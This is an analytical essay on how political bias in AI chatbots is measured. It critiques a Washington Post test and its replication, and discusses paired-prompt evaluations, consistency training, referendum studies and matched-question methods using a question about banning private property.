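GPT-5.5 gave 24 left-only answers, one right-only answer and five answers with both sides. With 30 questions, each answer counts for about 3 percentage points.

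Schorr calls Grok and Gemini by far the most balanced, but they were balanced in different ways. Gemini gave both sides on 28 questions and only the left's on two. Grok took one side on 22 questions, the left's on 12 and the right's on ten. Both therefore had two more left-only answers than right-only ones. Someone who asked Grok a single question would probably have got a one-sided answer, and would have had to ask many more to notice that Grok often took the other side.

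Google told the Post that it designs Gemini to give balanced responses that don't favour any ideology. Anthropic said that it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints equally and tests for bias before each launch. The other four companies had not commented when the Post published its results. The Post disclosed that it has a content partnership with OpenAI, whose model had the largest lean.

Some of the one-sided answers were about current political disputes. GPT-5.5 backed single-payer healthcare and higher taxes on the wealthy. Both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model argued against the death penalty, which The Decoder notes most Americans have supported for decades. Giving only one side of such a dispute does favour one of the main political camps, at least in the United States.

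### How rejecting an extreme proposal counts

The scoring works less well on the conquest question. If supporting conquest is the right-leaning position, a model that rejects it has given a left-only answer, though most Republicans would probably reject it too. The same problem arises with questions about whether Russia is an ally, whether to ban labour unions and whether America needs authoritarianism. A model that opposes authoritarian government agrees with nearly everyone in both parties, yet the scoring adds a point to its left-wing total.

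A question about banning private property would have the opposite effect. Supporting the ban would be the left-leaning position, so a model that rejected it would get a right-only score. The invented answer would get that score even without its praise of private property, and so would the same "no" from a model that favours high taxes and public healthcare.

Neither The Decoder nor Harrison mentions a question about private property, and neither identifies the question to which GPT-5.5 gave its single right-only answer. That question could plausibly have been about a radical left-wing proposal, because even a left-leaning model would usually reject one.

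The total therefore depends on which extremes the questions cover. Consider a model that gives both sides of every live dispute and rejects every extreme proposal outright. Let *n* be the number of questions, *r* the number of extreme proposals that the scorer classes as right-wing, and *l* the number that the scorer classes as left-wing. The model's left-only share is *r*/*n*, its right-only share is *l*/*n*, and the difference between them is

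(*r* − *l*) / *n*.

Suppose 11 of 30 questions are extreme and the model follows the same policy in each of the following cases. If all 11 proposals are right-wing, the model gets 37% left-only and 0% right-only, close to Claude's result in the Post's test. If all 11 are left-wing, the figures are reversed and the model appears to lean right. If six are right-wing and five are left-wing, it gets 20% left-only and 17% right-only, a little like Grok's result.

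Balancing the two kinds of extreme question would bring the difference close to zero, but 11 of the 30 questions would still reveal very little about which party the model favours. The model's one-sided answers to them would also still make it seem opinionated.

This may help explain why Arya gave 15 left-only answers and only one right-only answer in the Post's test, even though Gab, a right-wing social media platform, describes it as built with "Christian values and conservative principles". The Decoder suggests that Grok leaned left because xAI trained it on the same data as other chatbots, or on their output, and this could also be true of Arya. But even a model that its developers had succeeded in making conservative would get left-only scores for rejecting conquest and authoritarianism.

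Extreme questions can't explain Grok's answer on transgender rights, which gave only the right-leaning position and matched Elon Musk's public views. The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone deliberately adjusted the model on that topic. That is plausible, but one answer is weak evidence, especially when the model gave only the right-leaning position in nine other answers.

### Repeating the test under other conditions

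A critic of the Post's method repeated the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The critic was probably John-Clark Levin, because the write-up closely follows parts of his earlier essay, *ChatGPT Isn’t “Woke”* (2023). Levin heads research for Ray Kurzweil, who was Google's chief futurist until 2025, according to the Yorktown Institute's *John-Clark Levin*. This link to Google probably didn't bias the replication, since the results make two of Google's competitors look better. The critic did worry that the Post's findings would help President Trump pressure AI companies.

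The Post gave the models a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's question. The replication started with the same prompt, then removed its 30-word limit, then removed the rest of the prompt, and finally left out the extreme questions. The table shows how many answers gave only left-leaning arguments at each stage. The counts are calculated from the published percentages, which are consistent with five answers to each question.

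| Version of the test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's full system prompt | 80.0% (120 of 150) | 38.0% (57 of 150) |
| No word limit | 62.0% (93 of 150) | 16.7% (25 of 150) |
| No system prompt | 34.0% (51 of 150) | 9.3% (14 of 150) |
| No system prompt or extreme questions | 15.8% (15 of 95) | 0% (0 of 95) |

By the last stage, GPT-5.5 gave both sides 81.1% of the time and Claude did so every time.

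The last row has 95 answers because 19 of the 30 questions remained. The replication kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. Eleven questions failed this rule, which removed 55 answers from each model.

Subtracting the last row from the one above it gives the results for those 11 questions. GPT-5.5 gave 36 left-only answers out of 55, or about 65%, four times its rate on the remaining questions. Claude gave 14 out of 55, or about 25%, and these were all of its left-only answers when it had no system prompt. This is fairly strong evidence that the choice of questions inflated both models' measured lean.

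Removing the extreme questions lowered GPT-5.5's left-only share by 18 points, but that doesn't measure how much they inflated the Post's own figures. The replication had already removed the system prompt, which lowered the share by 46 points. With the full system prompt, GPT-5.5 gave 120 left-only answers. At most 55 of those can have been about the extreme questions, so at least 65 of its 95 answers to the other questions must have been left-only. If the replication had removed only the extreme questions, GPT-5.5's share would still have been 68% or more.

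Extreme questions therefore can't account for most of the 80% that the Post reported for GPT-5.5, but they could account for nearly all of Claude's result. Claude gave 57 left-only answers with the full system prompt, so as few as two may have been about live disputes.

The 0% for Claude is also less precise than it looks, because five answers to the same question are not independent and the sample has only 19 questions. A model that gave left-only answers to one in ten live disputes would still have about a 14% chance of giving none across 19 questions.

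### What the 30% rule keeps and removes

The rule would almost certainly remove the question of whether private property should be illegal. Democratic support in the 2020 YouGov poll could have been at most about 25%. The 2019 wording drew more support, but support among Democrats could have reached 30% only if they made up more than three quarters of the people who wanted abolition.

An assessor who followed the rule could instead ask a narrower question about property, such as one about government ownership of the largest corporations. That question would pass, based on the Issues & Insights figures.

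The rule works well against mislabelled questions. If the scorer treats conquest as the right-wing position, the question counts only if at least 30% of Republicans agree with that position. But the rule doesn't require the parties to disagree. Suppose 95% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans favour the left-leaning answer to some question. The remaining 35% of Republicans are enough to keep the question in, and a model that sides with the majority of both parties still gets a left-only score. A stricter rule could also require most Republicans to favour the right-leaning answer and most Democrats to favour the left-leaning one.

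The choice of threshold is a judgement. A 20% threshold might have kept more of the extreme questions, and a 50% threshold would have excluded some real disputes. The set of questions would also change as the parties' views change. Before Trump, many Republicans cited the evidence that tariffs do harm. A model that repeats this evidence today may get a left-leaning score because opinion within the party has moved, even if the model's answer hasn't. If economists still largely agree about tariffs, that answer is neutral by the expert baseline but slanted by the party baseline.

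### Whether the word limit was unfair

The word limit had a large effect. The invented answer about private property has 43 words, so a model would have had to cut it by about a third to meet the limit, even before adding anything about the other side.

The rest of the system prompt had no political content either. It asked for ninth-grade language, ruled out the first person and told the model not to give "the essay" a title. The replication removed these sentences one at a time. The sentence about the title seemed to matter more than the one about reading level, possibly because the word "essay" led the models to argue for one side, as essays often do. The difference was within the margin of error, so this explanation is a guess. Even so, instructions about style could raise GPT-5.5's left-only share from 34% to 80%.

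Most people don't give a chatbot instructions like these, so the answers without them are a better guide to what users see. The replication is more convincing than the Post's test on that point.

But a short answer doesn't have to be one-sided. Here is a two-sided answer to the property question in 25 words:

> Supporters say private property protects freedom and encourages investment, while critics say it concentrates wealth and power. Most democracies protect it but also regulate and tax it.

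Gemini had the same word limit as the other models and still gave both sides on 28 of 30 questions. To fit the limit, GPT-5.5 usually left out the right's arguments. If the limit had only made answers cruder, GPT-5.5 should have dropped the left's arguments about as often on live disputes. The Post's figures are therefore some evidence of a real tendency in GPT-5.5, though they overstate how often users would see it.

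Levin had described a similar pattern in 2023. At the time, ChatGPT gave both sides of almost any controversial topic when asked open-ended questions, but sometimes preferred Democratic positions when forced to choose. Levin also warned against reading much into a single reply, because ChatGPT had agreed that women should have a right to abortion and then, seconds later, that fetuses should have a right to life.

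### Mentioning both sides without treating them equally

The Post's categories recorded whether an answer included both sides, but not how it treated them. A model that mentioned the arguments for and against every policy but always recommended the left's position could get a perfect score for balance, even though few people would call it neutral.

The replication tested for this by rescoring the answers to the 19 remaining questions with stricter criteria. Two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, did the scoring, first checking each answer for any sign that it preferred one side's arguments or failed to take the other's seriously. GPT-5.5 showed at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of its answers, although only 21.1% failed to present the right's arguments in substance. Claude Opus 4.8 showed some preference for the left in 29.5% of its answers, all of which still took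 the right's arguments seriously.

Loaded questions could distort this measure. One was whether the government should decide what colleges teach or academic freedom should prevail, which implied that conservatives oppose academic freedom. A model that defended academic freedom might seem to lean left, even if most conservatives would agree with its answer.

The second criterion was therefore the political leaning of the whole answer, including the quality of its evidence, its framing, concessions and final recommendation. The table gives the results.

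| Overall leaning | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Left of centre, all degrees | 67.4% (64 of 95) | 15.8% (15 of 95) |
| Solidly left | 10.5% (10 of 95) | 0% |

The scorers judged 81.1% of Claude's answers even-handed. The contrast with the earlier measure is large for GPT-5.5, which presented only the left's arguments in 15.8% of these answers but leaned left overall more than four times as often. Most of these leans were moderate, but they were on questions that do divide the parties. The replication therefore supports the Post's conclusion that GPT-5.5 leans left but undermines the Post's estimate of how one-sided its answers are.

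The two tests gave different results because they used different prompts, questions and criteria. Differences in how they applied the Post's categories hardly contributed, since GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 178 of the reporter's 180 labels. The stricter criteria leave more room for judgement, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking of the two models.

A remaining lean also doesn't show that anybody intended it. Levin argued that it could be a side effect of training models to avoid hate speech. On the far right, openly hateful posts often appear alongside praise for mainstream conservatives, so a model that learns to avoid such posts may also learn to avoid ordinary conservative views. The hypothesis is reasonable, but Levin offered little direct evidence for it. The replication repeats the argument in similar words, which shouldn't count as independent support if Levin wrote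 both.

### Gemini's argument for conquest

A model may have to offer arguments for extreme positions to score as high as Gemini, whose 93% looks like the best result in the Post's test. According to The Decoder, Gemini was the only one of the six models to offer an argument for conquering territory, saying it could strengthen the American economy. Under the Post's scoring, this made its answer more balanced than one that simply rejected conquest.

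The question was whether the United States *should* pursue conquest, and a possible economic gain is a poor reason for a war that would kill people and break the United Nations Charter, which forbids taking territory by force. Mentioning the economic argument isn't the same as endorsing it, and a student writing about the history of empire might well want to know why governments thought conquest would be profitable. But a 30-word answer has little room to explain why the argument is weak, so a reader may conclude that the two sides have roughly equal cases.

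The Decoder objects to the whole test on related grounds, arguing that the right-leaning position on some topics conflicts with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so a model could satisfy the test's scoring only by treating facts or basic rights as matters of opinion. Hall, one of the researchers behind the original questions, also told Harrison that some facts or principles may need to outweigh how slanted an answer seems. This objection is strong for conquest, but it doesn't excuse one-sided answers about school vouchers or tax rates, which neither facts nor basic rights settle.

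The scoring also gives developers a bad incentive. If Gemini had rejected conquest outright, its left-only share would have risen from 7% to 10%. A company that wanted the lowest figure would train its model to write something good about every extreme proposal. Claude's behaviour in the replication seems more sensible. Without a system prompt, it gave both sides of every live dispute and was one-sided only on some of the extreme questions. The Post's method would count each of those one-sided answers as evidence of a left-wing lean.

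## Testing the answer with matched questions

A model may reject a ban on private property because it supports a market economy, favours the right, rejects nearly every proposed change, or tends to say no regardless of the question. All four explanations predict the same answer to the property question but different answers to related questions. An assessor can therefore reword and reverse the question, ask about an equally extreme proposal from the right and a series of milder ones, and check whether the answers stay the same when the format changes.

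### Rewording and reversing the question

The simplest check is to ask whether private property should be *legal*. If the model answers no to both questions, it has contradicted itself, and its first "no" tells us nothing about its view of property.

People are sensitive to this kind of wording too. In an experiment that the American researcher Donald Rugg reported in 1941, 54% of people with an opinion thought the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, but 75% thought it should not allow them. The two policies are the same, but "forbid" sounds harsher, as does "illegal". An assessor should therefore also ask whether the law should *allow* individuals and companies to own land and businesses, and repeat each version perhaps ten times.

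Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, built a measure of bias that cancels out a model's general tendency to agree or disagree. They took 89 statements from the Political Compass quiz and from a joint questionnaire of the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. GPT-4 reworded each statement and also wrote a version from the opposite political side. The researchers gave all three versions to 11 models, using ten introductions for each version, such as "Please give your opinion on the provided statement". They ran each prompt three times, which produced 88,110 answers.

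For the statements on one political side, let A be the number of answers that agree, D the number that disagree and N the number that are neutral. The model's score for that side is

B = (A − D) / (A + D + N),

and its overall bias is

(B_right − B_left) / 2.

The bias score runs from −1, for a model that always sides with the left, to 1, for one that always sides with the right. A model that disagrees with everything scores −1 for agreement with each side, so its bias score is zero.

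Reversal can only establish that a model's verdict is consistent, so it doesn't solve the problem of extreme questions. Suppose an assessor applied the formula only to the property question. A model that always rejects "private property should be illegal" and always accepts "private property should be legal" has a B_left of −1 and a B_right of 1, which gives a bias of 1. This is the furthest-right score possible, even though most Americans share the model's view.

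Good reversals are also hard to write. One statement in the study praises a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections. The reversed version is that it is crucial for a democratic leader to work cohesively with parliament. Someone could reject both, because many supporters of democracy think parliaments should make life difficult for leaders. "Private property should be legal" is a cleaner reversal because it changes only one word.

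Faulborn and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions generally leaned left, but the measured lean often changed with the wording. The Political Compass also exaggerated the lean of some models, including GPT-3.5, compared with the survey questions. The models were from the GPT-4 generation or earlier, so the paper's method is now more useful than its scores.

### Equally extreme questions from the other side

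One possible mirror question from the other political side is "Should the law forbid the government to own land and businesses?" Its wording closely matches the clearer version of the property question. If a model flatly rejects a ban on private ownership but gives the arguments for and against a ban on public ownership, that is some evidence that it leans right.

A model's stronger objection to banning private ownership than to banning public ownership would be weak evidence of a political lean, because the two bans aren't equally drastic. Banning private ownership would take away the land under people's homes. Banning public ownership would disturb most people less, at least at first, since a government could rent its courthouses and barracks. A model with no political lean might reasonably object more strongly to the first ban because of these consequences.

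Asking whether all taxation should be banned is also a flawed match for the private property question. A ban would leave no reliable money for the police and courts that protect ownership, so even a supporter of Nozick's minimal state might reject it as unworkable. A model's "no" would therefore be weak evidence of how it treats right-wing ideas.

The assessor could instead match proposals by how many people support them. Since 7% of Americans backed abolishing private property in the 2020 YouGov poll, the matched question would ask about a right-wing proposal with about the same support. But people can dislike one proposal because it seems cruel and another because it seems silly, so a model that answered the two in different tones wouldn't necessarily be biased.

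No two questions match exactly, so it's better to use several pairs and see whether the differences all go the same way. Suppose the assessor writes eight pairs and the model is gentler with the right-wing proposal in every one. If the differences came only from flaws in individual pairs, and each flaw was equally likely to favour either side, this would happen about once in 256 tests. The calculation fails if the pairs share a flaw, for instance if every left-wing proposal would affect far more people than its right-wing counterpart.

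### Anthropic's paired requests

Developers mostly avoid having to find equally extreme policies by pairing opposing requests for help. One user might ask for an essay arguing that private property makes people free, and another for one arguing that it makes them unfree. The assessor can check whether the model put the same effort into both without knowing which essay is right.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of this kind with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The nine task types include persuasive essays, stories, jokes, analysis of evidence and direct requests for an opinion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures. The first, even-handedness, is whether the model helps both sides with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low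 score. The other two measures are whether each answer acknowledged opposing perspectives and whether the model refused.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. Anthropic treated these four as about equal. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, more than any other model, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 35%, a figure Anthropic first published as 28%. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%.

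Anthropic has an interest in the result and its own model did the grading, so it also had GPT-5 grade a sample. The two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the gap between the two models' grades was largest for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only said that the issue was complex, while Claude failed the pair because that answer didn't do what the user had asked. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on whether an evasive answer counts as unequal help.

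The test also covers mainly American politics, gives every topic equal weight and looks at only one answer to one short prompt. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none, and Anthropic had found that system prompts can appreciably change a model's score. Other researchers can rerun the test because Anthropic published the material as *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*.

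Newer Claude models score close to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Most of the gain came from requests for funny stories that argue a political position and requests to persuade the user of something. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Anthropic has since upgraded the model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). With scores this high, the test is no longer much use for comparing the fairness of Claude models.

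A model could also score high on Anthropic's test and still give the invented answer about private property. It could write equally good essays for and against private ownership, then reject abolition and praise property for making people free when a user asks for its own view. The test mainly measures whether a model helps both sides equally well, so an assessor needs other questions to find out what position the model takes.

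### Training models to treat opposed requests alike

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test and then trained a model to pass it. They paired 50 left-coded subjects with right-coded ones, including socialism with capitalism, Karl Marx with Adam Smith, and regulation with deregulation. They used five templates to ask the model to describe or argue how good, bad, right or wrong each subject is, which gave 1,000 paired queries. In one example, GPT-5.5 refused to write a blanket attack on Islam but gave a long list of harms when asked for the same attack on Christianity.

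GPT-5.5 also scored sentiment consistency by comparing the rhetoric and framing of the two answers in each pair, and helpfulness consistency by rating how directly each answer did what the user had asked. A model can do well on sentiment and badly on helpfulness by hedging everything, or the reverse by writing whatever propaganda the user wants.

The table gives the scores, along with the researchers' results on Anthropic's even-handedness test. Qwen3-14B is a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

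| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

Models that scored about 90% for even-handedness scored about 40% for sentiment consistency, so whether a model seems to treat both sides equally can depend heavily on how closely the grader looks. Grok 4 scored 96% in Anthropic's own run, but a newer version scored 53% in a different set-up, and it's hard to know how much of the drop comes from each change.

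The name "helpfulness consistency" is misleading because the metric measures average helpfulness on political requests. The grader rates each answer separately, and Phan and colleagues average the ratings. A model that fully helped capitalism's defenders and refused to help socialism's would therefore score 50%, the same as one that half-helped both.

For the training, another model wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer on each topic. Gemini 3.1 Pro then placed each of Qwen's answers on a scale from 1 to 5 between the two samples, with the highest reward for a 3. To keep the model from earning that reward with noncommittal answers, the researchers multiplied it by a helpfulness rating, so a useless answer earned nothing however balanced it was. On other prompts, the reward depended only on helpfulness. About 500 prompts of each kind were enough to produce the improvement.

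Instructions alone worked less well. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website. Sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but partly because Claude became less helpful, with helpfulness falling from 64.3% to 52.4%.

The training treats the midpoint between a left-wing and a right-wing answer as balanced. This is reasonable for tax rates, but the midpoint between abolishing private property and keeping it would be a strange neutral answer. Phan and colleagues concede that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus. Their pairs have a similar problem. One matches Hasan Piker, a left-wing streamer, with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist, and an accurate writer would probably find worse things to report about Fuentes.

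If developers adopt this kind of training, the assessor's job becomes harder. A model trained on socialism and capitalism may treat that pair evenly and still favour one side on pairs it hasn't seen. The improvement on Anthropic's test, which uses quite different prompts, suggests that the training carries over. Writing new pairs for each assessment would still be sensible.

### From abolition to inheritance tax

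A model's answers about extreme proposals reveal little about which party it favors, so the assessor should also ask about milder ones and find where the model's verdict changes. The table lists a series of proposals in each direction, from the most drastic change to the least.

| Towards public control | Towards private control |
|---|---|
| Forbid individuals and companies to own land and businesses | Forbid the government to own land and businesses |
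| Take the largest corporations into public ownership | Sell all public schools and hospitals |
| Nationalise private electricity, water and railway companies | Sell public electricity, water and railway companies |
| Make owners of very large estates sell land to their tenants | Sell public farmland and forests |
| Introduce rent control | End existing rent control |
| Raise inheritance tax | Abolish inheritance tax |

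Some of these proposals make no sense in some countries. For example, a government can't nationalise a railway it already owns. The assessor can avoid this by inventing a country in which the state owns half the utilities and a fifth of the land, and some cities have rent control. An invented country also keeps the model from repeating the result of a real vote.

Let *u* be the number of proposals towards public control that the model accepts, and *v* the number towards private control. A simple measure of its lean on property is

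(*v* − *u*) / 6.

A model that accepts only the three mildest proposals on the left of the table scores −0.5, and one that accepts only the three mildest on the right scores 0.5. Both would say no to abolishing private property.

The series works best if a model that accepts one proposal also accepts every milder one in the same column. The sociologist Louis Guttman developed scales of this kind in the 1940s. By a common rule of thumb, at least 90% of the answers should fit the expected order. With 12 proposals, that allows one answer out of place (92% fit) but not two (83%).

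The order is debatable, especially for land reform. Making large landowners sell to their tenants interferes heavily with existing owners but creates many new ones, as it did in Japan and Taiwan after the Second World War. Someone who values private property because it makes people independent might support land reform and oppose rent control. An assessor who finds this pattern in a model's answers should read its reasons before treating the pattern as noise.

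Rent control is also difficult because a model that rejects it may be following the experts. In a 2012 University of Chicago survey of prominent economists, 81% disagreed that limits on rent increases had improved the supply and quality of affordable housing in cities such as New York, and only 2% agreed. A model's answer on the inheritance tax proposal is better evidence of a lean because it depends more on values.

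### Models that reject almost every proposal

A model can score zero on this measure by accepting equally many proposals in each direction or by accepting none. There is good evidence that some models reject nearly everything. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) asked models to vote in 48 Swiss referenda held between March 2021 and March 2026. The models read the summary from the government's official booklet and answered only yes or no.

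In German, Grok 4.20 voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral's model on only 8. Barmettler separated the proposals where yes was the progressive answer from those where it was the conservative one. Grok voted no on 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones. For Mistral, the figures were 78% and 88%. Both models opposed change in either direction, though a modest lean could easily go unnoticed with so few yes votes.

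A "no" from such a model is very weak evidence that it supports a market economy. If the model rejects abolishing private property 94% of the time and market supporters do so 98% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.04.

Reversing the question won't reveal this kind of aversion to change. Private property is already legal, so a model biased towards the status quo will consistently answer that it should be legal and that it shouldn't be illegal. The proposals to increase private control are more useful, because a model with this bias will reject those too.

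Another, more direct test borrows from Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's *The Reversal Test* (2006), a paper on detecting status quo bias. The assessor invents a second country, where the state has owned all land and businesses for a century, and asks the model whether the country should let individuals and companies own them. A supporter of a market economy would say yes, while a model that only dislikes change would say no and would probably warn about disruption in much the same words it used against abolition.

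Barmettler's other experiment suggests that the wording of the milder proposals also matters. He gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views, and compared the answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models agreed most with the left. But in the referenda, most of the eight models he could analyse agreed most with the centre and centre-right parties. The average correlation between how far right a party was and how often a model agreed with it was −0.77 on the questionnaire and 0.34 in the referenda. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict which parties it would vote with.

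Barmettler thinks the most likely explanation is that models favour progressive principles but become cautious when a bill comes with costs, and that left-wing parties back more changes. This fits Grok and Mistral well but GPT-5.4 less well, because GPT-5.4 voted yes about half the time and matched the actual result in 97.9% of the referenda. It may have memorised many of the results from its training data. Barmettler argues that memorisation couldn't explain the move to the centre, but it might, because centre parties in Switzerland are usually on the winning side and a model that had memorised the results would often agree with them. The models did about as well on votes held after their release, which supports his argument, although there were few such votes.

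An assessor should ask about each proposal both as a principle and as a bill. For example, "The government should own the railways" is a principle, while a bill would specify the price, the date and what happens to the current shareholders. If the model accepts the principle but rejects the bill, the assessor should report both answers.

### One-word answers and open answers

Most of the evidence on political bias comes from tests that make a model choose from a few options. Paul Röttger and colleagues criticised this practice in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). They found that models gave substantively different answers to the Political Compass when they didn't have to pick an option. The answers also depended on how the researchers forced the choice, and changed again when the models could reply at length. A score from one version of the test therefore depends partly on its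 instructions.

In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues gave the Political Compass to eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, in 14 languages and under 300 combinations of wording, answer format, option order and other conditions. Most of the models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the language, the phrasing of the instructions and the answer format all significantly affected the scores. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before choosing also shifted its position systematically.

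They describe the total variation in a model's score as the sum of two parts: how much its answers vary under the same prompt, and how much its average answer varies between prompts. The same calculation works for the property question. If *p* is the probability of a "no" under a given wording, the total variance is

average of *p*(1 − *p*) across wordings + variance of *p* across wordings.

A model that says no half the time under every wording has a total variance of 0.25, all of it from randomness within each wording. A model that always says no under half the wordings and always says yes under the rest has the same total variance, but all of it comes from the wording. Repeating the same question would average out the randomness, but the effect of wording would remain until the assessor changed the wording too.

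Debevc and colleagues also worked out how the quiz calculates its scores by submitting 372 random sets of answers to its website. Only 18 of the 62 statements affect the economic score, and changing the answer to one of them from one extreme to the other moves that score by an average of 1.11 points on a scale from −10 to 10. Random answers typically give an economic score about two points from the centre, and over many attempts those scores average close to the centre. So a small model with a score near zero may be moderate, or its answers may barely depend on the questions.

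Some comparisons between models are still useful despite wording effects. Barmettler cites a 2026 study by Sakhawat and colleagues in which differences between models explained over 90% of the variation in answers and phrasing less than 2%. The share that each factor explains depends on how different the models and the prompts are, so this doesn't necessarily conflict with the results from Debevc and colleagues. Rewording the question won't change which of two models is further left if they are far apart, but it may well do so if they are close together. It can certainly affect whether an assessor calls either of them centrist.

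Language can affect answers even more than phrasing. In Barmettler's referenda, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh 97.9% of the time, while Mistral's model did so only half the time. Mistral's model supported 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. The Romansh figure excludes the 42% of questions the model refused to answer, and counting every refusal as a no would lower it to about 48%. Testing the model only in German would therefore have suggested a strong aversion to change that barely appeared in its Romansh answers.

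For the property question, the assessor should collect one-word answers, open answers, and answers in which the model discusses the issue before choosing. If the model says "no" when limited to one word but presents both sides in an open answer, that would reveal a preference users seldom see. A commenter on *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* similarly argued that forced answers bring out tendencies which models may compensate for in realistic conversations. Open answers are better evidence of how the model affects its users, but forced answers are still useful because those tendencies could reappear when somebody asks for a short answer, much as GPT-5.5 became more one-sided under the Washington Post's word limit.

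Classifying open answers introduces its own errors. Faulborn and colleagues trained a program to sort answers into agreement, disagreement, neutral and unrelated. To keep its labels accurate, they had to discard about a third of the data, the answers it classified with the least confidence. Those may well have included many of the most balanced answers, so dropping unclear cases could make a model look more opinionated than it is.

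Forcing a choice can also produce refusals. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of the Swiss proposals when it had only the short German summary, but on 13% when it had the full booklet. The assessor shouldn't treat such refusals as neutral answers.

### What each pattern would mean

The table shows what each explanation of the original "no" predicts for the other matched questions. The last column covers the invented country where the state owns all land and businesses.

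| Explanation | Should private property be legal? | Proposals towards public control | Proposals towards private control | Allow private ownership where the state owns everything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan lean to the right | Yes | Rejects nearly all, including a higher inheritance tax | Accepts several | Yes |
| Partisan lean to the left | Yes | Accepts the milder ones | Rejects nearly all | Probably yes, with limits |
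| Market commitment without a partisan lean | Yes | Rejects the drastic ones and gives both sides of the mild ones | Rejects the drastic ones and gives both sides of the mild ones | Yes |
| Aversion to change | Yes | Rejects nearly all | Rejects nearly all | No |
| Habit of saying no | No | Rejects all | Rejects all | No |
| Noise | Changes with the wording | Accepts some, in no clear order | Accepts some, in no clear order | Changes with the wording |

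A model can fit more than one row. Most centre-left parties support a market economy, so a model that accepts rent control and a higher inheritance tax may still support private ownership of most businesses. A cautious model may also have a lean that shows only on the mildest proposals, which would cause the least disruption.

Six proposals in each direction are too few to prove a small lean. Suppose a model accepts four proposals towards private control and none towards public control. If four acceptances fell at random among the 12 proposals, all four would be on the same side about 6% of the time. The assessor would need more proposals, because asking the same 12 questions again wouldn't help.

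Some of the matched questions should be about subjects other than property. A model that opposes nationalisation and wants lower taxes agrees with the economic right, but it could agree with the left on immigration, policing and abortion. Its answers on property alone can't show whether it favours a party or markets. If its answers on these other subjects also match the right's, a partisan lean becomes the better explanation.

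## Judging the praise: wording, omissions and who does the rating

Two models that give the same verdict on every matched question can still describe private property very differently. To judge the praise, an assessor has to look at how the model words it and what it leaves out, and then decide whose reaction matters.

### Four versions of the answer

All four answers below are invented, and all of them reject a ban. Version C is the answer used as the example so far.

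> Version A: No, private property should not be illegal.
>
> Version B: No, private property should not be illegal. Its supporters argue that ownership gives people some independence from the state and from one another, and that it encourages them to work and invest.
>
> Version C: No, private property should not be illegal. Owning things gives people some independence from the state and from one another, and it encourages them to work and invest, which is why societies that protect private property tend to be freer and more prosperous.
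>
> Version D: No, private property should not be illegal. Owning things gives people some independence, and it encourages them to work and invest. But the laws that protect owners also keep other people off land and out of workplaces they need, and many owners inherited what they have and did nothing to earn it.

Version A adds nothing to the verdict, so the user doesn't learn why the model rejects a ban.

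Version B also reports what supporters argue. That report would be accurate even if the arguments were bad, so a socialist could accept everything after the first sentence. But a user who reads only the supporters' arguments may think there are no others. "Supporters point out" implies that the supporters are correct, while "supporters claim" suggests that they may be wrong, so an assessor should check whether a model uses one verb for the right and the other for the left.

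Version C makes the same claims in the model's own voice. It also adds a bigger one, that these effects explain why some societies are freer and more prosperous than others.

Version D keeps the claims about independence, work and investment but drops the one about whole societies. It adds G. A. Cohen's objection that property rights restrict people who don't own things, and another about whether owners deserve what they have. Since the verdict is still "no", the answer implies either that the benefits outweigh these harms or that a ban would be a bad remedy for them. The answer would be better if it stated which.

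### Which parts of the praise are factual

One way to separate factual claims about private property from value claims is to ask whether two people who agree on all its measurable effects could still disagree about the claim.

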